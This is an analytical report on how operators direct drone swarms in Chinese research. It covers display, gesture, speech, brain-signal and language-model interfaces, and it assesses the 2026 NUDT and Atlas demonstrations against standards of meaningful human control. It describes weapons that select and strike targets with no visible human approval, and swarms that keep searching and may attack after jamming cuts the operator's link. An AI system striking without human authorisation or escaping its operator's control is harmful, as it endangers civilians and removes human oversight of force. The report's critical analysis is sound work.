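# Human-Swarm Interfaces in Chinese Research: Displays, Gestures and Brain Signals for Directing Drone Swarms

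## What a human-swarm interface does and how to judge the control it gives

A human-swarm interface is the equipment and software a person uses to observe and direct a swarm. A swarm is a group of drones or other robots that coordinate among themselves, so the person gives orders to the group rather than to each machine. The interface can be a map on a laptop, a microphone, a camera that tracks the operator's hands, or a cap of electrodes that records brain activity. Chinese researchers have tried all of these, and in 2026 Chinese television showed a test in which one operator was in charge of about 200 drones.

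Swarms have civilian uses such as search and rescue and sea exploration. When the drones carry weapons, the interface's design matters legally and morally because it can affect how far the operator decides on an engagement, meaning the selection of a particular target and the use of force against it. An operator may choose each target or only send the swarm towards an area and leave the rest to software, and these two kinds of control can look much alike on a screen.

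### Why one person cannot fly a swarm by hand

Large remotely piloted aircraft each need many people to operate them. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) cite an estimate that it takes up to 168 people to keep one American Predator in the air for 24 hours. A swarm is supposed to let one person direct many robots, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider controlling each robot directly both impossible and counterproductive.

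Swarms are difficult to control partly because they have so many possible interactions and states. Two hundred drones form 19,900 pairs, and any pair might collide or need to exchange a message. Even if each drone could only be "searching" or "returning", the group would have 2 to the power of 200 possible states. Engineers call this the state space explosion. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019), a paper for the European Union's network of disarmament think tanks, connects it with a loss of situational awareness, meaning that the operator no longer has a correct picture of what is going on. Operators can also lose situational awareness when they have too little to do, because their attention drifts.

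Designers therefore leave spacing, routes and obstacle avoidance to software and have the person direct the group. Some of the best field evidence that this works comes from OFFSET, a programme that the US military research agency DARPA ran at mock towns on military training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the one commander in the final exercise. The commander drove none of the vehicles. According to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, commanders selected a "play", a prepared group manoeuvre, and made small adjustments to it. An algorithm estimated workload from physiological sensor data. The estimate frequently crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time, but the commander still completed the missions. This is good evidence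 that one trained person can direct a hundred robots. However, a workload estimate measures effort and gives little information on whether the commander understood what any particular vehicle was about to do.

Kolling, Sycara, Lewis and two co-authors published the first survey of human-swarm interaction in 2016. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) covers the work that followed. Barca, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, mentions a system that let one person supervise 174 ground and air vehicles, but such numbers are exceptional. Researchers have tested most interfaces in simulation or with a few robots, usually with the operator close by, although real swarms will mostly work out of sight. Each team has also built its own interface, which makes results hard to compare.

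### The control loop

Suppose a commander sends forty drones, some with cameras and others with explosives, into a valley to find and destroy a truck that carries a rocket launcher. The drones report their positions, battery levels and whatever the cameras have picked up. Software condenses these reports into a display, perhaps one outline for the whole group and a symbol for each suspected truck. The commander looks at the display and gives an order. Other software translates the order into a task or destination for each drone. The drones carry out the order, and their next reports show the commander what has changed.

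Some information is lost between the swarm and the operator. Live updates from every drone need a lot of radio capacity, and Verbruggen points out that sending the swarm's status through a leader drone saves capacity but adds delay. Operators also tend to judge a swarm by its visible shape, which is a poor guide to how well it is performing.

In the translation step, one drone may receive the order and assign tasks to all the others, the order may pass down through squad leaders, or it may go to every drone at once. In the last case, each drone works out its own part, sometimes through an auction in which the drones bid for tasks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli explain that broadcasting the order removes the single point of failure but can make specific actions harder to predict.

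Barca sorts the ways an operator can influence a swarm into four classes: selecting a behaviour from a library, changing a parameter such as the distance between drones, altering the environment, and steering a leader that the others follow. Operators usually alter the environment by placing virtual markers that attract or repel the robots. In one simulation, operators used such markers to control up to 50,000 virtual aircraft. Group size therefore need not limit an interface much, provided the operator gives up control of individual aircraft.

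A swarm also needs time to rearrange itself after an order, and a second order before it has finished can make things worse. Verbruggen gives the example of a half-scattered swarm that scatters further when the operator keeps telling it to join up. The operator does better to wait, a remedy researchers call "neglect benevolence," but waiting is counterintuitive, especially under fire.

### Steering, intent and targets

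Orders to a swarm differ in how much they determine. A steering command, such as "turn left" or "spread out", sets only the group's movement or shape. In the valley, the commander might move the drones two kilometres north and stretch them into a line, which determines where the cameras point but nothing about the truck.

An intent-level command states a goal and leaves the method to the swarm. Given the command "Search the valley floor", for example, software divides the ground into strips and assigns drones to them. Such a command works only if programmers have defined its terms beforehand. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a swarm that must look for red things and form a protective boundary around them, which requires programmers to define "red thing" and "protective boundary". They class this as a low-level command and reserve "higher-level intent" for looser goals, such as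 securing the perimeter of a fire, but both kinds leave the method to the swarm.

With a target-level command, the operator names, approves or rejects a particular target. The operator might touch the symbol of a truck and order an attack on it, or the software might propose the truck and wait for a decision. In DARPA's CODE programme, for example, unmanned vehicles recommended actions and a supervisor could approve them, refuse them or ask for more data. Even when the operator picks the target, the swarm may assign the attack to whichever drone is close enough and carries the right payload.

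"Search the valley and destroy any launcher you find" is an intent-level command, although it sounds like an order about a particular target. The commander describes a class of objects, and recognition software selects the individual launcher. Software can also select the target when an operator picks a behaviour from a library, because drones on a search task may switch to tracking or even targeting once they detect the object of interest. The presence of an "attack" button is therefore weak evidence that a person chose what to attack.

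### How brain signals become commands

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into commands for a machine. Most BCIs that need no surgery use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's faint voltages through electrodes on the scalp. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that the skull and the fluid beneath it blur and weaken these voltages. Movement and nearby electronics also add noise. Software cleans the recording, extracts features such as the strength of a brain rhythm, and then assigns them to one of the available commands.

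Recording brain signals well takes careful preparation. In *A High-Speed Visual BCI Based on Hybrid Frequency–Phase–Space Encoding*, an experiment at Tsinghua University, fifteen volunteers sat 70 centimetres from a screen with chin and forehead on a rest, so that head movements would not contaminate the signal. An operator in a moving vehicle could not keep that still. Each volunteer also wore a cap with 256 gel-filled electrodes, of which the researchers used 66 over the back of the head.

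The Tsinghua team used the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP), an EEG rhythm that matches the frequency of a flickering object the person is looking at. Suppose a screen shows four boxes that flicker 8.57, 10, 12 and 15 times a second, a set that recurs in the experiments listed in *Optimal Stimulus Properties for Steady-State Visually Evoked Potential Brain–Computer Interfaces*. The 10-hertz box means "turn left". When the operator looks at it, activity over the visual area at the back of the brain strengthens at 10 hertz and at multiples such as 20 and 30. Software compares the recording with all four frequencies, picks the best match and sends the corresponding order.

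*A visual imagery paradigm for BCI strategies using imagined flickering patterns* stresses that this method is limited by its need for a steady gaze. The EEG shows which box the person looked at. The designer decides what that box means, and could have given the same box a different label, such as "attack".

Movement-related signals do not require a flickering stimulus. The mu and beta rhythms, found over the brain areas that govern movement, fall or rise in power when a person moves a limb or imagines doing so. *Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces based on different paradigms* calls these changes event-related desynchronisation and synchronisation. Because the pattern differs between the left and right hands, a designer can map one to "left" and the other to "right". Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 53.7% of participants failed to gain effective control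 through imagined movement, compared with about 10% for both SSVEP and a third kind of signal, the P300, which is a positive voltage peak about 300 milliseconds after a person notices an awaited stimulus.

### How much one selection conveys

Researchers compare BCIs by information transfer rate, the number of bits of choice that an interface conveys per minute. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. For a single selection among N options with accuracy P, the number of bits is

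B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

The first term is the information a perfect selection would convey, and the other two subtract the uncertainty that errors leave. With four options and 90% accuracy, the first term is log₂ 4 = 2, the second is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ −0.137, and the third is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/3) ≈ −0.491. The sum is about 1.37 bits, so getting one selection in ten wrong removes nearly a third of the information. At one selection every four seconds, the rate would be about 20.6 bits per minute.

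Measured results are in the same range. *Autonomous Parameter Adjustment for SSVEP-Based BCIs with a Novel BCI Wizard* reports on 61 people who spelled a phrase using four flickering boxes. One person, with 89.39% accuracy, reached 9.66 bits per minute, or roughly one selection every eight seconds. Another made no errors and reached 29.47 bits per minute. *Technical system of electroencephalography-based brain–computer interface* cites about 210 bits per minute for the best systems under laboratory conditions.

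Even these rates are too slow for flying a swarm drone by drone. Sending each of 200 drones one of four orders requires 400 bits, which would take the error-free speller nearly 14 minutes and the 210-bit system almost two. A BCI for a swarm therefore has to send commands to the whole group or to a few of its members.

The formula also rests on assumptions that fit weapons control poorly. *An Efficient Frequency Recognition Method Based on Likelihood Ratio Test* lists them: every option is equally likely, accuracy is the same for all options, and errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. The options are not equally likely for an operator who steers for an hour and attacks once. The formula also treats mistaking "left" for "right" the same as mistaking "left" for "attack". It can mislead about speed too. *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language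 Models* describes how the slower of two users who produce the same correct text can score a higher rate if the calculation ignores how they corrected their errors. Most importantly, approval of a strike conveys at most one bit, regardless of how much the operator knew about the target.

### What meaningful human control asks for

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Much of the debate is about "meaningful human control", broadly the requirement that a person understand and effectively decide on a use of force. According to the chair's summary of a 2016 expert meeting, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote, with swarms "it would be unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained".

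The phrase has no agreed meaning. Verbruggen found scholars using it for the person's place in the decision process, the stages of targeting at which a person can intervene, a legal device that keeps someone responsible, and a design principle. At the time of her paper, Russia and the United States opposed making it the focus of the talks. Even so, she sees growing agreement that control takes more than pressing a button and that the operator must stay critically engaged.

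Her comparison of two American air-defence systems shows how commanders can have further control. Before a mission, commanders of the Aegis naval system write a doctrine that limits how it may act in specific situations, and someone must insert a physical key before a missile can fire. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose among ready-made modes on a display. Some analysts conclude that Aegis reflects the intent of its commander, while Patriot reflects the intent of its designers and testers. Verbruggen makes the same point about swarm playbooks. It is disputed whether orders to a whole group can ever be enough.

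### Five questions to put to each system

There is no agreed test of the control an interface gives, but the known problems of swarm control suggest questions to ask about any interface: who names the target, what the operator can see, how long the operator has to decide, whether the operator can revoke an order, and what happens when the link fails.

Naming the target comes first because it distinguishes a commander who picks the truck from one who only orders a search. Approving a software proposal falls between the two. That approval is a real decision if the operator sometimes says no and has grounds for doing so. Verbruggen warns of operators who accept a recommended action without assessing it critically.

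Those grounds depend on the display. A commander who sees only a symbol labelled "launcher" has to trust the recognition software, but one who sees live video of the truck and the houses around it can check the label independently. Barca recommends that interfaces show when the swarm's predictions are uncertain, so that users can find errors and adjust their trust.

An operator can use even a good picture of the swarm only if there is time to study it. The delay in the reports, the time taken to read the display and the delay in the order all reduce the time available. An operator who must suddenly take over after a period of calm supervision needs even longer to work out what is wrong. Verbruggen concludes that swarms may be unsuitable where decisions are urgent, as they are in many military uses.

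The commander might approve the attack and then see a bus pull up beside the truck. A "cancel" button helps only if the message reaches the drone before the drone hits the truck, and if the drone's software still accepts the command. When a swarm's behaviour emerges from local interactions between drones, some researchers doubt that an operator can reliably abort a mission once the swarm starts acting unexpectedly.

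An opponent will try to jam the link, and Barca found no interface yet that tolerates long delays. Decentralised swarms cope best with lost communications but are less predictable. Once the link is lost, only what people fixed in advance still constrains the drones. When the US Air Force tested Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. They had to learn to specify a "box" instead, an area within which the drones found their own paths. Such a box can keep the drones inside the valley after radio contact is lost. Instructions written before take-off determine whether they then hover, fly home or attack the truck.

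## Single-operator consoles shown on Chinese television in 2026

In 2026 the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) showed two systems in which one person supervises a large drone swarm from a screen. The first, tested by the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university, reportedly lets one person control more than 200 drones. The second, Atlas, comes from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) and reportedly allows up to 96 drones per operator. The claims about both systems come from Chinese state media and their interviewees, and no independent observer has verified them.

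### The NUDT test

CCTV broadcast the NUDT test on 20 January 2026 in a defence news programme. The Indian broadcaster NDTV relayed the details from Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. The footage showed researchers monitoring the live status of several drones on a screen. Each drone could reportedly switch between reconnaissance, distraction and striking. The Italian newspaper Il Giornale describes a single operator watching dozens of aircraft in real time as they change roles.

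Both published accounts describe people watching, but neither mentions anyone giving the swarm an order, such as drawing a search area, choosing a target or approving an attack. Someone may have done all of these things off camera.

According to NDTV, CCTV reported that one person "can control" more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at once from several vehicles. CCTV was describing a capability, but the drone news site DroneXL (2026) wrote that the army had broadcast footage of one operator directing 200 drones. If the screen tracked dozens of aircraft, as Il Giornale reports, the footage does not show one person controlling more than 200.

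Swarms of 200 drones had flown before. The Chinese journalist 马, in *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行*, reported that China and the United States kept breaking each other's records for fixed-wing swarms between 2015 and 2017, ending with China's flight of 200. Yicai Global credits CETC with a launch of that size. NUDT added the single operator and the division of labour among the drones. The accounts of the broadcast give no figures for the operator's workload, interventions or error rate, whereas the researchers who studied DARPA's OFFSET exercise estimated its commander's workload.

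Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at NUDT's school of intelligent science, told CCTV that each drone carries an "intelligent algorithm" and that the drones form a collaborative swarm through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". He said some drones scout, some jam the enemy or act as decoys, and others attack.

Xiang's quoted remarks do not explain how the drones negotiate. The drones might use an auction, as other swarms do. After the scouts found a radar, each nearby drone would calculate how well placed it was to attack, based on its distance, battery and payload. The drones would compare these values by radio, and the best-placed one would attack. The remarks also do not make clear whether a person or the software decides to attack the radar in the first place.

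The difference matters because drones can switch roles, so a scout on the operator's screen can become an attacker. The rules for that switch come from training before the mission. According to CCTV, the swarm acquired its autonomy through extensive "offline" training in simulators and real flights, so the engineers who designed the training greatly influenced what the drones do later.

### Atlas from search to strike

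Atlas consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. One Swarm-2 carries 48 fixed-wing drones. The command vehicle can control 96, the load of two launchers, according to Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026). CCTV compared the operator to one person flying about 100 kites. Tate described an earlier CETC video of a 48-tube launcher on an armoured vehicle in *China likely to deploy new multiple UAV launcher in near future*, and Swarm-2 had already appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. On 25 March 2026, CCTV presented the whole process, from search to strike, as new.

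Technicians set up three similar-looking targets on a test range. The Hong Kong journalist 吳 reported in *有片｜「阿特拉斯」無人機蜂群作戰系統首亮相 單人可操控96架* that the swarm's main task was to strike the one that represented a command vehicle. CCTV+, CCTV's video agency, released a 79-second version of the footage, *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), with a shot list and translated commentary from Zhang Wei, an engineer at CETC's intelligent technology institute. Together these accounts show in some detail what people do in the system.

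| Step | What the accounts report | Human input |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Technicians place three targets; the swarm is to strike the command vehicle | Stated for the placing of the targets, implied for the task |
| Choosing the drones | The type and order of drones can follow the needs of the mission | Implied; no account names who chooses |
| Search | The system carries out "coordinated reconnaissance" | Absent |
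| Identification | The swarm "autonomously identified" the command vehicle | Absent |
| Launch | Swarm-2 releases one drone every three seconds | Unclear; an operator is visible "working" |
| Permission to strike | Zhang announces an "autonomous strike" | No approval visible or stated |
| Approach | A drone locks on and sends back video | Zhang watches and comments |
| Impact | The drone hits the target | Absent |

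The operator appears in only one entry on the shot list, between the launch and the views of the screens. The entry doesn't specify what the operator is doing, which could be ordering the launch, checking batteries or something else.

Zhang's commentary is more informative. He announces that the swarm has identified the command vehicle, then says, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." A human decision could have come between these two statements. His "we" may refer to a colleague about to press a button, in which case a person approved the target and "autonomous" describes only the flight to it. Or he may say "we" because that is how engineers talk about their own machines. No account mentions a request for permission or an answer, so neither reading has much other support. As the drone closes in, Zhang says, "Let's see if it can hit it", as a spectator would.

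The accounts also disagree about the order of events. In CCTV+'s text, the system identifies the command vehicle, then opens the launcher and sends the drones. EurAsian Times (2026) puts the launch before the identification. CCTV+'s shot list also begins with the launch, though editors can rearrange shots. If identification comes first, a commander can examine the finding and easily reject it while the attack drones are still in their tubes. If the launch comes first, the commander has to examine the finding during the flight. CCTV+'s text does not explain what carried out the reconnaissance before the launcher opened. It may have been reconnaissance drones from an earlier launch, since Atlas can send those ahead of the others.

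Even taken at face value, the identification is a modest result, because a system that picked one of the three targets at random would be right a third of the time. Five correct picks in a row would be much more convincing, since luck would produce them only once in 243 attempts, but the accounts describe a single success and mention no other trials. Technicians had placed all three targets on a range, and the system had to tell one from two others that resembled it. The test did not show whether the software can tell a command vehicle from a civilian lorry, or notice people standing next to a target.

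The exercise resembles one that CETC had set for others years earlier. 马 describes a CETC swarm contest whose rules forbade human intervention from take-off to landing. In one event, the drones had to search an area for targets, tell real ones from false ones and hit the real ones. Contestants lost points for hitting false targets and could not use satellite positioning. The contest shows that CETC was aiming for full autonomy years before Zhang spoke of it on television, but it does not prove that Atlas works without human approval.

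### The five questions

In the Atlas test, people named a kind of target and software picked the individual object. This is an intent-level command, like "destroy any launcher you find". Wang Yunfei, a Chinese military affairs expert, described much the same arrangement to the state-run newspaper Global Times. According to Report's summary, he said the drones recognise targets, divide up tasks and plan routes independently. ZDNet Korea's *한 사람이 드론 100대 조종"…中 드론 군집 기술 어디까지* also gives his reason, that direct human control alone cannot cope with such demanding work. That is a good reason to let software find and label targets, but not to let it attack them without human approval. Accounts of the NUDT test do not identify any target, so it is unclear who would have named one.

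The Atlas operator probably has more to look at than the NUDT operator. The Atlas screens showed the test range, the swarm, a "designated target" and video from a drone as it flew towards that target. An operator could in principle use this video to notice that the software had picked the wrong vehicle. However, Zhang turned to the video only after he had announced the strike, and no operator can follow 96 video feeds at once. The chance of catching a mistake therefore depends heavily on which feed the software shows, and when. The NUDT screen displayed the status of the drones, which does not help an operator check what a drone is about to hit.

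None of the accounts gives the time between identification and impact. It can't be worked out from CCTV+'s video either, because the whole clip lasts 79 seconds and a Swarm-2, launching one drone every three seconds, needs 2 minutes and 21 seconds to launch all 48. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, Atlas drones can circle over a target and watch it before they attack, which would give an operator time to study the picture. Wang also expects Atlas to carry out saturation attacks, which overwhelm air defences with many drones at once. Circling is hard to reconcile with that use, and one person would need far longer to approve many targets than to approve one.

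No account of either system mentions an abort command, a recall or a test in which the operator changed a decision. The engineers probably built some recall function, since test ranges need one for safety, but only a demonstration could show whether it still works on a drone in its final dive.

The accounts are most informative about what happens when the link fails. Xiang told CCTV that his team had developed an anti-jamming algorithm and tested it under electromagnetic interference. Drones that carry it can plan their own flight paths under jamming and continue a coverage search, in which the swarm divides up an area so that no part goes unseen. Il Giornale reports that drones that lose communications and navigation switch automatically to an offline mode, continue to look for targets and can even guide loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that circle until they dive at a target.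 Continuing to search after losing contact does no harm in itself, but if the swarm can also attack, jamming removes the operator's last chance to intervene while the weapon remains in use. Xiang's quoted words cover only the search, so the claim about guiding munitions relies on the newspaper's second-hand summary.

For Atlas, 吳 reports three properties that Zhang attributes to drone swarms. They can interact without communications and finish a task with no signal, they can navigate without satellites, and large mixed groups can act with full autonomy, which Zhang described with a colloquial phrase for having the final say oneself. The first property is puzzling because drones normally need some kind of link to interact, and 吳 does not explain how they do so without one. The third may be more an ambition than a current ability. All three concern a swarm that manages without its operator,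 yet neither Zhang nor Xiang is quoted on any limit that applies without the operator, such as a time after which the drones must turn back.

### Two broadcasts behind many reports

Wide coverage of the two demonstrations can make the evidence look broader than it is. NDTV relied on the South China Morning Post, which relied on CCTV. The Azerbaijani agency Report relied on the Turkish agency Anadolu, which relied on CCTV and Global Times. When such reports agree, they confirm only what CCTV broadcast. Some also introduce errors. SlashGear, for example, says the Atlas drones hit "those targets", while CCTV+ describes a hit on one target. SlashGear does say that everything known about Atlas comes from state media and state-affiliated experts, and that none of it has been independently confirmed.

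Xiang and Zhang, who explained the systems on television, both have good reason to emphasise what their drones can do alone. Xiang works at the university that ran the first test, and Zhang works at the company that makes Atlas. A broadcaster that wants to impress viewers at home and abroad has the same incentive.

The trade publication Army Recognition considers the Atlas broadcast important because it covered the full process and not just the hardware. Film of a launch and a hit is better evidence than a vehicle parked at an air show, and it is reasonable to believe that CETC can launch these drones in quick succession and that at least one struck a target. The edited film cannot establish much more, because the launch, the screens and the impact could come from different flights, and the accounts of the strike do not give the number of drones in the air. To test the claim of a single operator,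 an outsider would need an uncut recording of the console with a clock in view, a log of every input, and results from repeated trials, including failures.

The lack of any visible approval is harder to interpret, since editors might have cut that step as dull. Chinese state media do show the person who decides in other footage, so there is no general rule against it. ITHome's *我国陆军无人机机群实战化演练影像首次公开，发射导弹打击可疑快艇* (2026) describes film of an army exercise with a group of drones, released by the state news agency Xinhua in July 2026, in which remote operators lock onto an unidentified uncrewed speedboat and fire a missile at it. UDN's *能匍匐會排爆！大陸人形機器兵首亮相 與機器狼組戰場搭檔* mentions an urban combat drill with four-legged "robot wolves" in which people kept control of the key actions. The producers of the Atlas footage chose to feature the identification and the "autonomous strike", and apparently did not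 think a human approval, if there was one, was worth including. Their choice is weak evidence of how the system works, though somewhat better evidence of what its makers are proud of.

### CETC's five capabilities

In September 2026 CETC's intelligent technology institute published an article on how to judge a swarm. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, summarised it for Global Times. The institute warns readers against being impressed by the sight of hundreds of drones in the air, because "looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective". It proposes five core capabilities to evaluate instead:

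- survivability, which includes recovery from losses, jamming and broken communications;
- situational awareness, which includes screening targets and seeing through camouflage;
- planning and decision-making, which covers formations, routes and the allocation of tasks;
- mission execution, from reconnaissance to precision strikes and the assessment of damage;
- autonomous learning and evolution.

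The five items do not include human control, and Liang's summary does not mention an operator, an approval step or a way to call off an attack. "Decision-making" here refers to the swarm's own decisions. CETC may still consider human control, since a newspaper article about technical performance might leave out rules of command. But the list describes what makes a swarm effective in battle, and a customer could rate a swarm highly on every item and still not know whether an operator can stop it.

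The institute is fairly open about weaknesses, some of which bear on the March demonstration. It considers swarms of identical drones mature, but says mixed groups that work across air, land and sea still have trouble with jamming. This suggests that Zhang's fully autonomous mixed groups were at least partly a goal. The institute also wants better recognition of small targets in cluttered surroundings, which is harder than recognizing three vehicles on a test range. It complains about hype in the industry and asks for more testing under realistic conditions, much as an outside critic of the broadcasts would.

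### Newer systems at Zhuhai

Previews of the 2026 Airshow China, scheduled for 7 to 13 December in Zhuhai, included several more ways to direct uncrewed weapons as a group. Global Times' *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* describes Hongshan, a system made by a subsidiary of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. Hongshan connects different types of drones, ground vehicles and boats, combines their reconnaissance, simulates the battlefield, generates strike plans with AI and assesses the results. For the show, the company planned to send orders from a command centre in Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away, through satellite and drone data links.

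An AI-generated strike plan could give a commander more influence than Atlas appears to, since a person can read and reject a plan before anything takes off. The company promises "effective control and traceability", but Global Times does not report who approves a plan or whether the commander can remove individual targets from it. Song Zhongping, a military affairs expert, told the newspaper that equipment at the far end of the satellite link also needs to make decisions autonomously to make up for the delay. The equipment would then make some decisions instead of the commander. The show may not reveal how many, because the company planned to present the whole process in simulation. *Triển lãm Chu Hải 2026*, on the Vietnamese site Báo Mới, cautions that drones that coordinate in a programmed scenario may still be unable to organise a fight under heavy jamming.

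In other exhibits, the launch vehicle is uncrewed as well. CCTV News' *“车带蜂群”组合、无人战车 中国航展亮点抢先看* (2026) previewed an uncrewed combat vehicle that can carry swarm drones. Legal Daily's *采用新能源动力、可联网智能作战，细看航展“无人军团”* (2026) describes an uncrewed tracked launcher, one of a group of export models, that carries dozens of light loitering munitions and can fire many of them in a short time, like a rocket launcher. The munitions then cruise over an area extending more than ten kilometres and, in the promotional description, search for enemy targets and attack them autonomously. As described, the last decision a person could make is to fire the munitions towards an area, before anyone knows what they will find there, whereas a crew firing ordinary rockets has to decide where each salvo will land.

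## Task menus and spoken goals: commands that state what the operator wants

The 2026 broadcasts showed people watching swarms but not giving them orders. Chinese research papers describe how operators give orders, and in much more detail. A 2018 design let an operator direct up to four simulated drones by touch, gesture and speech. By 2025, researchers were using language models to turn a spoken sentence into a plan for a group. Over these years, the operator's job shifted from flying aircraft to assigning tasks, and software took over more of the decisions between the order and the flight, including, in some designs, the choice of target.

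### From flying to assigning tasks

The 2018 design came from the Xi'an computing institute of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state-owned aircraft group. In a conventional system, adding drones means adding operators, who then have to coordinate with one another. To reduce staffing, the institute's engineers put one operator in charge of a whole formation. The operator assigns missions and adjusts decisions, while the drones observe their surroundings and carry out actions. A "function allocation module" sets how much the drones may do on their own.

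This module varies how decisions are divided between the operator and the drones. The drones work with little intervention on routine tasks in familiar settings, but the operator takes over most operations when the task is safety-critical or the setting is unknown. The engineers also wanted to monitor the operator's physical condition and adjust the drones' autonomy to it. When interference cuts the radio link, the drones gain autonomy so that they can still finish the task. The engineers did not explain what should happen when these rules conflict, as they would if jamming began during an attack.

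The operator can touch a screen, gesture in front of a camera or speak, and neural networks combine the signals into one instruction. If the likeliest reading is far enough ahead of the second likeliest, the software accepts it as the instruction. Otherwise it outputs both, each marked as uncertain. The software also predicts from the situation what the operator probably intends and, if the instruction differs, suggests the closest match. This helps with misheard words, but it could work against an operator who has just noticed something the software has not, for example by treating a sudden order to break off as a mistake.

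The display overlays computer graphics on live video and shows whether the instruction has gone out and how the drones are carrying it out. The test version also had a map, navigation data and engine parameters, so the operator still had some of a pilot's instruments.

After two hours of training, ten people used the system in simulation to steer between one and four drones around air masses, no-fly zones and moving objects. With four drones, combined input took 3 seconds per reaction and was 89.85% accurate, compared with 4.5 seconds and 89.01% for the touch screen alone. With one drone, the touch screen was faster and more accurate, and with three it was still slightly more accurate. Combining the channels saved time with several drones but did little for accuracy. The engineers concluded that one operator could control more than four drones, but they published results only for up to four.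 The test also covered only steering around obstacles, not choosing a target.

*Miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms*, a review by Wang, Liu and colleagues at NUDT (2020), divides the technology of small fixed-wing swarms into seven areas: architecture, communication networks, decision-making and planning, aircraft, swarm flight, safety, and command and control. Listing command separately from decision-making and planning suggests that the researchers saw much of the planning as work for the swarm's own software. Both this review and the AVIC design cite a 2009 Chinese survey on supervisory control, in which a person sets tasks and monitors machines that control themselves. Researchers now use language models to put this older idea into practice.

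Later work turned to the ground station, the software and equipment from which an operator runs the drones. In *Prototyping of UAV swarm control software*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier research and interviewed experts, who found existing stations inflexible and hard to adapt to different drones. The team then drew a low-fidelity prototype, a rough mock-up of the screens, which organises planning for large swarms of mixed types and adds an AI panel. Evaluators checked it against usability principles and gave it an overall satisfaction rating of 89%.

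That figure reflects opinions of a mock-up and does not measure how well anyone can run a swarm with it. The faults the evaluators found are more useful. They thought the visual warnings were too easy to miss and found little besides the AI panel and a warning bar that would prevent errors. They suggested adding sound to the warnings and disabling controls that would produce a wrong setting. Both faults matter more for a supervisor than for a pilot, because a supervisor who assigns a task and then waits depends on warnings to know when to step in.

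In *Design of Command and Control Software for Cross-domain Unmanned Swarm System*, Ke, Luo and Yang (2024) of the China Ship Development and Design Center describe command software they built for a swarm of several kinds of uncrewed platforms. They tested it in a combat scenario, found that it could make some decisions on its own, and took this as evidence that it was fit for combat. Like the CETC institute's five capabilities, this standard measures autonomy but not the commander's control.

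### Drones in a group chat

In 2023 a team led by Li Xuelong at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an replaced the task menu with conversation. The team used large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can produce ordinary language and computer code. *Research allows UAV swarms to 'talk' in 'group chat'* (Zhao and Qin, 2023), a China Daily article, describes how a person writes an instruction in a shared chat and the drones divide the work according to their abilities, telling one another in human language what they see and hear. According to a news item reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the team built the system on InternLM, a Chinese open-source model.

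In one experiment, the operator asked five drones to find a key in a field. The drones split up the area and photographed suspicious objects. One of them detected a key and posted a picture in the chat. After the operator confirmed it was the right key, the drones discussed what to do and sent the one with a claw to pick it up.

The confirmation is a target-level decision, and a fairly good one, because the person looked at a photograph, not just a label, and the drone with the claw waited for the answer. If the drone carried explosives, the same pause would let a person refuse an attack. But the conditions were easy, since the key did not move, nobody was in a hurry and there was only one picture to judge. The demonstration video that the Bangkok Post described came from the university, and the news reports give no failure rate.

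The South China Morning Post reported that the chat makes the machines' thinking transparent to humans. A person can read the drones' messages to one another, which is harder when drones exchange numerical bids for tasks. However, a language model can write a plausible reason for a choice even if that reason did not produce the choice. A chat also becomes unreadable as the swarm grows. If 200 drones each post one message a minute, the operator receives more than three a second.

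Zhao Bin, a member of the team, told China Daily that the biggest obstacle was translating human language into machine language. He expected a typical application within about two years. In 2025, researchers at the same university published a system that deals with this translation and tested it with human operators.

### One order, from sentence to flight

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning framework for disaster rescue and gives the example of an order to three drones. Two are to go immediately to a collapsed building with a red roof in area B and look for signs of life, while the third relays communications from high altitude. To carry out this order with a conventional system, an operator would have to find the building's coordinates, plan two routes around obstacles, switch on the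 thermal cameras, position the relay drone and keep watching all three.

In the framework, a speech recognition program first turns the order into text. The software combines this text with the earlier dialogue, the current state of the site and the drones, and any marks the operator has drawn on an image. A vision-language model labels the objects in the drones' video.

A language model then turns the order into a goal by filling in a form with fields for the type of task, the target, the priority, any constraints and the area. The target field takes an object's identification number or its coordinates, so "the collapsed building with a red roof" becomes one specific building at this point. If area B contains two such buildings, or dust covers the roof, the software may pick the wrong one. The form has no field for recording a second candidate.

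Next, the model splits the goal into subtasks and keeps dividing them until each is simple enough for one drone. It uses a knowledge base with the drones' performance data, standard rescue tactics and the available software commands. The order does not state how low to fly or what pattern to follow when looking for signs of life. Ji and colleagues note that a zigzag sweep suits a wide search and a tight circle around the building suits a damage assessment. The model has to infer which pattern the operator wants, and whoever wrote the knowledge base influences that choice.

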